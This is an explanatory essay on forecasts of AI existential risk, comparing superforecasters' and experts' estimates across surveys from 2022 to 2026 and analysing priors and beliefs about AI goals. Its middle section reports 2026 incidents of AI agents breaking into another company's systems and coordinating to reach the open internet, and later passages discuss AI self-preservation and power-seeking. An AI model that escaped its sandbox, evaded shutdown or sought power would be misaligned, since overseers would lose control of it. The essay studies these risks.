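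Two of the questions described AI developments that would not have changed either group's median estimate. One was the appearance of at least five academic review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps, all made entirely by AI. The other was AI models in different fields independently showing goals such as self-preservation, in at least four peer-reviewed examples. Events that people already expect can't raise their estimates much, and Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show such goals and thought more would follow.

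Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would have lowered their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened. The same result would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

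Treating colleagues' opinions as evidence is sensible, because colleagues may have noticed something a forecaster missed. But if every skeptic waits for the other skeptics to update first, the group may respond slowly to new evidence even though each member is willing to change their estimate.

The groups also disagreed about how much a theoretical advance should change their estimates. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' would not change. Someone who was never convinced by theoretical arguments for danger has little reason to be reassured by such a solution.

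To find more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk.

### Why eight weeks of debate changed so little

During the 2023 study, the concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's change was 250 times as large in percentage points, but the two changes were similar in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

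An innocent explanation for this near-absence of change is that a debate mostly supplies arguments, and many participants had been hearing these arguments for months or years. An argument that someone has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of about 1 when they hear it again, so it gives them almost no reason to revise their estimate. The participants who credited news events for their revisions were responding to new information.

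The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior, reason perfectly and have common knowledge of each other's estimates must end up with the same estimate. People who keep disagreeing must therefore have different priors, doubt each other's reasoning, or reason imperfectly. The first two explanations probably apply here, given how little the median skeptic would have learned from alignment researchers changing their minds. The theorem doesn't show whose prior is better, so the failure to converge isn't evidence against either side in particular.

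Even evidence both groups agreed on would not have brought them together quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, answering the best question would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Blake, whose estimate was 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose estimate was 22.9%. If evaluators found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening their gap from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The expected gap is 21.5 points.

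The two sides are therefore expected to move closer mainly because the concerned participants would become less worried if the finding didn't appear. The concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Xander would have added ten percentage points because it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Zoe would have been slightly less worried because it would show that people were testing systems well enough to catch the problem.

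### What evaluators have found since

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and judged the model unlikely to be able to maintain copies of itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and in 2026 some did part of what the question describes.

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, according to Insider.gr's Greek retelling of a *Bloomberg* article. The researchers running the test hadn't known. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had coordinated to reach the open internet.

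These incidents are evidence that AI agents can get past barriers and work together in ways nobody asked for. They don't settle the 2023 question, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities, including the ability to avoid being switched off. Breaking into another company's computers doesn't show that a system could keep itself running there while people tried to remove it. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

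How far the incidents should move a forecaster depends on how much more likely they were if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose an incident like this by 2026 had a 60% chance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. The evidence then triples the odds, so a skeptic at 0.12% should move to about 0.36%. That would be a full response to the evidence, even though the new estimate would still look like a refusal to take the incident seriously. Critics should judge the response by how much the odds change, which requires an estimate from before July to compare with the later one.

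### How the forecasts changed between 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began with 339 experts and also includes about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. When two surveys use different people, a change in the median may reflect only who answered.

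The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in two of the panel's surveys, along with those of the public. The first survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth (Wave 8), in April and May 2026, both asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Members answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (epoch).

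| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. In 2025, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, and nine months later they most often chose "technology of the century". This is good evidence that superforecasters can revise their views about AI. Some of them may have been following the experts, whose 2025 answers the Institute had published, rather than responding to AI itself, but that still counts as updating.

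The superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

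Multiplying 80% by one half gives the superforecasters about a 40% chance of general intelligence by 2047. In a 2023 review of Carlsmith's report, superforecasters gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070. The forecasters and definitions differed, so the 23-year shift is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the panel's other results.

The superforecasters came to expect a larger effect from AI, but these questions don't measure whether they also came to expect more risk. A technology can reach level 9 by curing diseases or by killing people, and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

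### Catastrophe forecasts in 2022 and 2026

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about danger and used the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The 2022 figures here come from the tournament, including the 0.01% for 2030 that the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports, and the 2026 medians come from Insider.gr.

| Catastrophe caused by AI, by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Panel experts, 2026 |
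|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though about half the time to 2030 had already passed. Their estimate for 2100 rose by only about an eighth, from 2.13% to 2.4%. These two sets of answers are the closest comparison available because they use the same threshold and dates. But the 2026 panel is a different, smaller group of superforecasters who did not spend months debating in teams, so the change in the 2100 estimate could easily be noise. The tenfold rise is harder to dismiss, though people find such small probabilities hard to estimate.

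Wave 9 has no published figures comparable to the 0.38% for extinction or the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. If superforecasters still thought that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, their 2.4% for AI catastrophe would imply about 0.43% for extinction from AI, but nobody has published a new estimate of that share.

The figure for 2100 changed little, which is the best evidence in these surveys that the superforecasters failed to update. Suppose a forecaster thinks very capable AI poses the same small risk every year after it arrives. Moving its arrival from 2070 to 2047 increases the years of risk before 2100 from 30 to 53, which should raise the total risk by about three-quarters. The superforecasters' estimate rose by far less. Some of them may have become more hopeful about controlling AI, which would offset the earlier date. Others may have thought all along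 that most of the risk came from people misusing weaker systems. Without their written reasons, it's hard to tell whether they held these views or gave about 2% out of habit.

The experts' figures are much less comparable. The AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, but the first figure came from 30 people and the second from a much broader panel that includes economists and policy researchers. The drop probably reflects this change in the panel more than any new reassurance. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from a factor of nearly six to about two, mostly for the same reason, so some of the original gap may have come from how the tournament's experts were chosen.

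The panel also gave conditional forecasts for different speeds of progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, and in the "slow" one it remains a capable assistant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid. Forecasters on both sides reasoned that fast progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

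According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters at about 5% by 2100. The rapid scenario includes machines with human physical skills, which removes one obstacle that skeptics cited in 2023. If the superforecasters' estimate still only doubles, most of their doubt must concern what such machines would do or how people would respond.

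Superforecasters were willing to predict smaller harms. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. A forecaster who simply assumed that the world would stay the same would be unlikely to give such a high estimate.

Since superforecasters already expect such an event, it can't move them far when it comes. The chance of catastrophe after the event can be at most the original chance divided by the chance of the event:

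2.4% / 0.70 ≈ 3.4%.

Even if every future that ends in catastrophe included a smaller disaster first, seeing that disaster should raise the estimate only from 2.4% to 3.4%. A small revision after a deadly accident would therefore be consistent with their earlier forecasts. The evaluators' finding is a much better test of whether evidence moves them, because the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance and expected it to raise the estimate about tenfold.

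Both surveys ended before the July incidents, so they show how superforecasters responded to a year of fast progress but not to AI agents breaking into another company's systems.

### Other forecasts from 2026

AI researchers as a whole have also become more worried, at least in their survey answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%.

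That doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%. If a few more had answered 5%, the median would have fallen below 10%. Only about one in ten invited researchers responded, and the question covers loss of power as well as death, so the result can't be compared directly with the panel's 5% for a catastrophe.

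The newest forecasts come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. The columnist Tim Harford reported in September 2026 that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The panel's superforecasters and experts both gave figures under those limits, so the published results don't favour either group. The AI systems also gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, almost as high as the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for the whole period to 2100.

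AI forecasters have earned some trust on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. AI systems also learn from human writing, including the forecasts of superforecasters and their critics, so AI estimates aren't an independent check on either group.

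## How much of the low estimates these priors account for

A prior can lower superforecasters' estimates of extinction without explaining much of the gap between their estimates and experts'. If both groups think extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe, both sets of estimates fall, and the gap may hardly change.

### Splitting the gap in two

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a factor of 7.9. That gap splits into the same two steps as before, catastrophe and extinction given catastrophe:

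(12% / 2.13%) × (25% / 18%) ≈ 5.6 × 1.4 ≈ 7.9.

The factor of 1.4 accounts for about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. If the superforecasters had shared the experts' 25% chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, with their other estimates unchanged, their extinction estimate would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%. The belief that humanity is hard to wipe out therefore explains little of the gap by itself, but it lowers both groups' estimates much more. If every AI catastrophe ended in extinction, the superforecasters' estimate would be 2.13% instead of 0.38%, and the experts' would be 12% instead of 3%.

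The split looks different for earlier dates. On Hadshar's figures for 2050, the groups' extinction estimates differed by a factor of 37, the product of a factor of 6.8 for catastrophe and 5.4 for extinction given catastrophe. Differing views of humanity's durability then account for nearly half the gap. The superforecasters may have thought that AI in the 2040s could kill a tenth of humanity but not everyone.

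These factors are rough because they are ratios of medians. The 2050 split is especially unreliable because it depends on a median of 0.03%.

### Testing the slow-change explanation

If the superforecasters' estimates were low mainly because they expected slow change, those estimates should move closer to the experts' when the superforecasters assume that capable AI arrives fairly soon and when the question covers a longer period. The organizers asked about both in a survey after the tournament. In the table, "human-level AI" means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. "Transformative growth" again means growth of more than 15% in a year.

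| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative growth happens by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative growth happens by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

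The first row differs from the tournament's medians because it includes only the people who answered the later survey.

Assuming human-level AI by 2070 narrows the gap from a factor of 8.9 to a factor of 6, and moving the deadline to 2200 narrows it to 2.3. Together, the two changes remove about three-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Expectations about timing therefore seem to explain more of the 2022 disagreement than durability does. The result is rough because only 21 to 23 experts answered and people tend to choose round numbers. If the median expert had said 10% instead of 7%, the final gap would have been 3.3 instead of 2.3.

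The later deadline matters mostly because the experts expected the danger to be over by then. Their estimate rises only from 6% by 2100 to 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters' rises from 1% to 3%. If human-level AI arrived in 2070, a 1% risk by 2100 would mean about 0.03% a year, and at that rate the risk would reach 4.3% by 2200. The superforecasters' estimate is lower than that, so they seem to have expected a small, lasting danger that perhaps declines slowly, whereas the experts expected a short and much more dangerous period.

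Some skeptics also had specific reasons for expecting slow change. In the 2023 study, Kim argued that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Books made it easier to write more books, and computer chips helped people design better chips. Kim also doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI research back, since Google could afford to hire many more and chose not to. If so, an AI researcher that cost as much as a human might change little. Xander replied that AI researchers would be far cheaper and would soon improve. People can test this disagreement by measuring the price and output of AI research, so Kim's position isn't just a preference for the status quo.

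The 2023 study is less useful for testing whether timing explains the gap in extinction estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction separately only up to 2100, and on that question the skeptics and the concerned group were very far apart. For later periods, each participant gave a single probability for a wide set of bad outcomes that included widespread misery. The two groups came close on that set over a thousand years, but we can't tell whether they would also have converged on extinction.

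| How AI leads to extinction by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use it to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

The ratios use unrounded figures (the 0.02% is closer to 0.015%).

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cut the population to below half its 2023 level without causing extinction. The medians were 5% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. Adding the three kinds of extinction brings the total chance of a disaster at least this severe to 20.5% for the concerned group and about 1.06% for the skeptics. Extinction makes up 76% of the concerned group's total but only about 6% of the skeptics'. The groups therefore differed by a factor of 19 on the chance of a disaster and by a factor of 13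 on the chance that it would end in extinction if one happened.

In this study, nearly half the gap on a logarithmic scale comes from disagreement about whether AI would kill everyone rather than half of humanity. But the skeptics' 6% reflects doubt both that an AI could kill the last survivors and that it would have any reason to.

### What an AI would want

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the disagreement was about AI's goals. Skeptics accepted that a capable AI might have goals that led it to kill everyone, but they saw no good reason to think such goals were much more likely than others.

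Gus imagined a machine that was as happy doing pure mathematics as killing people. Flint thought an AI looking for resources would leave Earth quickly, since nearly all resources are elsewhere. Ash and Dean argued that violence and deception have serious downsides, so an AI would often have easier ways to get what it wanted. Another skeptic expected AI to absorb human values from its human training data. Blake doubted that an AI could understand the world brilliantly and still spend its existence grabbing resources for some narrow purpose.

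The concerned group relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI would have the same reasons to gather resources, avoid being switched off and prevent interference under very different goals, so killing people could serve almost any of them. Stella thought this could be true even of a limited goal, and that someone would eventually build an AI with an unlimited one. A safe system with limited powers might be unable to stop it. She also warned that an AI can imitate people without thinking like them, much as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like one. Such a system might behave well in training and badly in a new situation.

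Blake had suggested peaceful purposes an AI might have, such as exploring the universe or creating beauty. A moderator replied that all of them require energy, and that an AI could kill everyone by accident if it cooled the planet to help its data centres run. Blake answered that a clever AI could find plentiful energy without competing with people, and that it might have no urge to multiply because it has no genes to pass on.

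Gus's estimates show roughly how much beliefs about an AI's goals can matter. He put the chance that a highly capable AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and the overall chance of existential catastrophe at 0.5%. If all his risk came from such an AI, raising the 15% to 100% would raise his overall estimate to 3.3%, which is nearly seven times as high but still well below the concerned group's 20%. The rest of his doubt must concern other steps, such as whether anyone would build the AI by 2100 or whether it could succeed.

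People's beliefs about whether AI will have its own goals often go with their beliefs about whether we can control it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw future AI as a tool without its own goals and tended to think we could always switch it off. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all the experts, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

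Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and that those least familiar with it were the least worried. Only about a tenth of the people he invited responded, and worry may lead people to read about the idea rather than the other way round. Unfamiliarity can't explain the 2023 skeptics' views, because they had spent weeks discussing the idea.

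### Is the view about goals a status-quo prior?

Base rates and status-quo priors probably account for part of the low estimates from people who think of AI as a tool. Every earlier machine has been a tool, and they expect the next to be one too.

The argument that few goals require killing everyone doesn't depend on past events. People who make it count the possible goals and treat them as roughly equally likely. The concerned group instead counts the goals that would be easier to achieve with people out of the way, and gets a much larger share. Neither side has a good way to decide how likely each goal is, since developers don't pick goals at random.

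A status-quo prior affects the next step, when a forecaster concludes that an AI with no wish to kill people would leave them alive. People need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, so they would survive alongside a very powerful AI that doesn't care about them only if it left all of these alone.

Wesley, from the concerned group, suggested a way to tell the prior from beliefs about AI. He asked Blake to imagine that an alien species much more intelligent than humans arrived on Earth, and that oxygen was poisonous to it. Someone who thought humans would be fine even then would be relying on a general belief in human survival, while a person terrified of the aliens but calm about AI would need specific reasons for treating AI differently. Blake accepted the distinction. But when Wesley asked whether he thought an AI that advanced would be harmless or would just arrive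 after 2100, Blake said he didn't discount either possibility.

Blake also said that he didn't know whether people would invent adequate safeguards in time. Wesley couldn't see how that led to an estimate of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless futures that nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can foresee what will happen, it takes a further assumption to conclude that people survive in nearly all the unforeseen cases. That assumption is a status-quo prior, and it seems to account for much of Blake's low estimate.

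Still, the skeptics' views on goals were open to evidence. Nine of the 11 said they would become more worried if, by 2030, developers tried to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fit that example, but it would meet the full condition only if developers also tried to disable or destroy the system. Most of the nine expected to change their estimates only slightly.

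### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

Different priors would explain why the best question for 2030 reduces the median pair's disagreement so little. If both sides interpret the evidence the same way, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a disagreement about a single fact with an invented example. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both think that AGI would bring a 60% chance of doom. Alice's overall estimate is 60% and Bob's is 1%, but if AGI arrives, Bob's rises to 60% and the disagreement disappears. On the study's measure, learning whether AGI arrives would close about 40% of their disagreement on average. For the median pair of real participants, no question closed nearly as much of the disagreement.

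But the low figure doesn't prove that priors are responsible. The two sides might disagree about facts that nobody will know until long after 2030, such as whether people can control AI that is much more capable than they are. The researchers might also have missed a better question. And pairs varied widely around the median. The same question would close 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, from the concerned group.

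One question in the study asked whether AI would produce transformative growth by 2070. Learning the answer would have widened the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Because participants interpreted such growth in opposite ways, this result isn't a good test of whether more time would reduce their disagreement.

### Telling the explanations apart

The gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates has several possible explanations besides priors. The tournament may have attracted experts who were already unusually worried about AI. People may also trust their own community's judgment so much that an old difference persists, whatever first caused it. Asking for percentages instead of odds may have raised one group's answers more than the other's. Rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts may have drawn them towards their group's usual figure.

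A status-quo prior should lower estimates of extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones, which these explanations don't obviously predict. Participants in the 2023 study were asked about both, using the same life-satisfaction scale on which the median country had scored 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in wide use, median country above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
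| Powerful AI in wide use, median country between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Extinction caused by AI, all three kinds | 15.5% | 0.06% |

The skeptics thought AI was far less likely to kill everyone than the concerned group did, but also much less likely to make the typical country happier than any country was in 2023. They gave a combined 56% to the three outcomes in the middle rows, which are closest to the present, while the concerned group gave them 26%. Optimism about AI's goals alone would not produce this pattern, because someone who expected AI to be friendly should think very good futures are more likely.

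The table also allows a rough estimate of the prior's strength. The skeptics' odds were about four times lower than the concerned group's for the very good outcome and about 300 times lower for extinction. If a general preference for the familiar lowered the odds of both extremes by the same factor, it would account for a factor of four, or about a quarter of the extinction gap on a logarithmic scale. That estimate could be too low, because living standards have improved greatly before but humans have never gone extinct, so a forecaster may have a stronger prior against extinction.

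The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Since nuclear war involves no dispute about AI's goals, the similar ratios suggest that something more general than beliefs about AI separates superforecasters from experts. Superforecasters may have a lower prior for disasters that have never happened, or people who choose to study a danger may tend to think it is large.

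Experts' forecasts outside their own fields would help show how much priors account for the low estimates. If AI experts also gave high estimates for nuclear extinction, that would point to a general difference in priors, while high estimates for AI alone would point to special knowledge or self-selection. Hadshar reports a separate median for each hazard, so we can't tell whether the same people gave low or high estimates throughout.

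*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) tests a rival explanation by considering whether participants were weighing evidence carefully or looking for support for what they already believed. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think this fits a search for confirming evidence, which is easier when no result will soon prove anyone wrong. But people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive decades from now would also make extreme forecasts only for distant dates, though it is harder to explain their overestimates of other people's forecasts that way. In either case, the findings concern the high estimates and don't explain the low ones.

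The skeptics' revisions suggest that they didn't take their numbers from a shared base rate. Their final estimates in 2023 ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000. Eight of the 11 were above the 0.039% that Laplace's rule gives for extinction from all causes. One skeptic raised a tiny estimate tenfold after realizing that any change over the next seven years would almost certainly be upwards, then changed it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic." The lowest initial estimate, one in a billion, was a typing error, which the skeptic corrected to one in a million.

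Coding participants' written reasons could provide better evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted most of the arguments into four areas: whether AI will develop in time, what goals it will have, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well people will respond. They quote participants on each but don't report how estimates varied with the arguments people used. Coders who couldn't see the forecasts could mark which participants relied on humanity's record of survival and which on claims about AI, and compare the two groups' estimates. A difference still might not show that the reasons shaped the estimates, because people may settle on a number first and find reasons for it afterwards.

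An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to read about either humanity's long survival or the species that humans have wiped out before giving their estimates. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much the starting comparison matters. The closest evidence in the 2023 study comes from one concerned participant, whose estimate fell from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that modern humans might be less to blame for the extinction of other human species than the participant had thought. That change lowers the odds by a little under a third.
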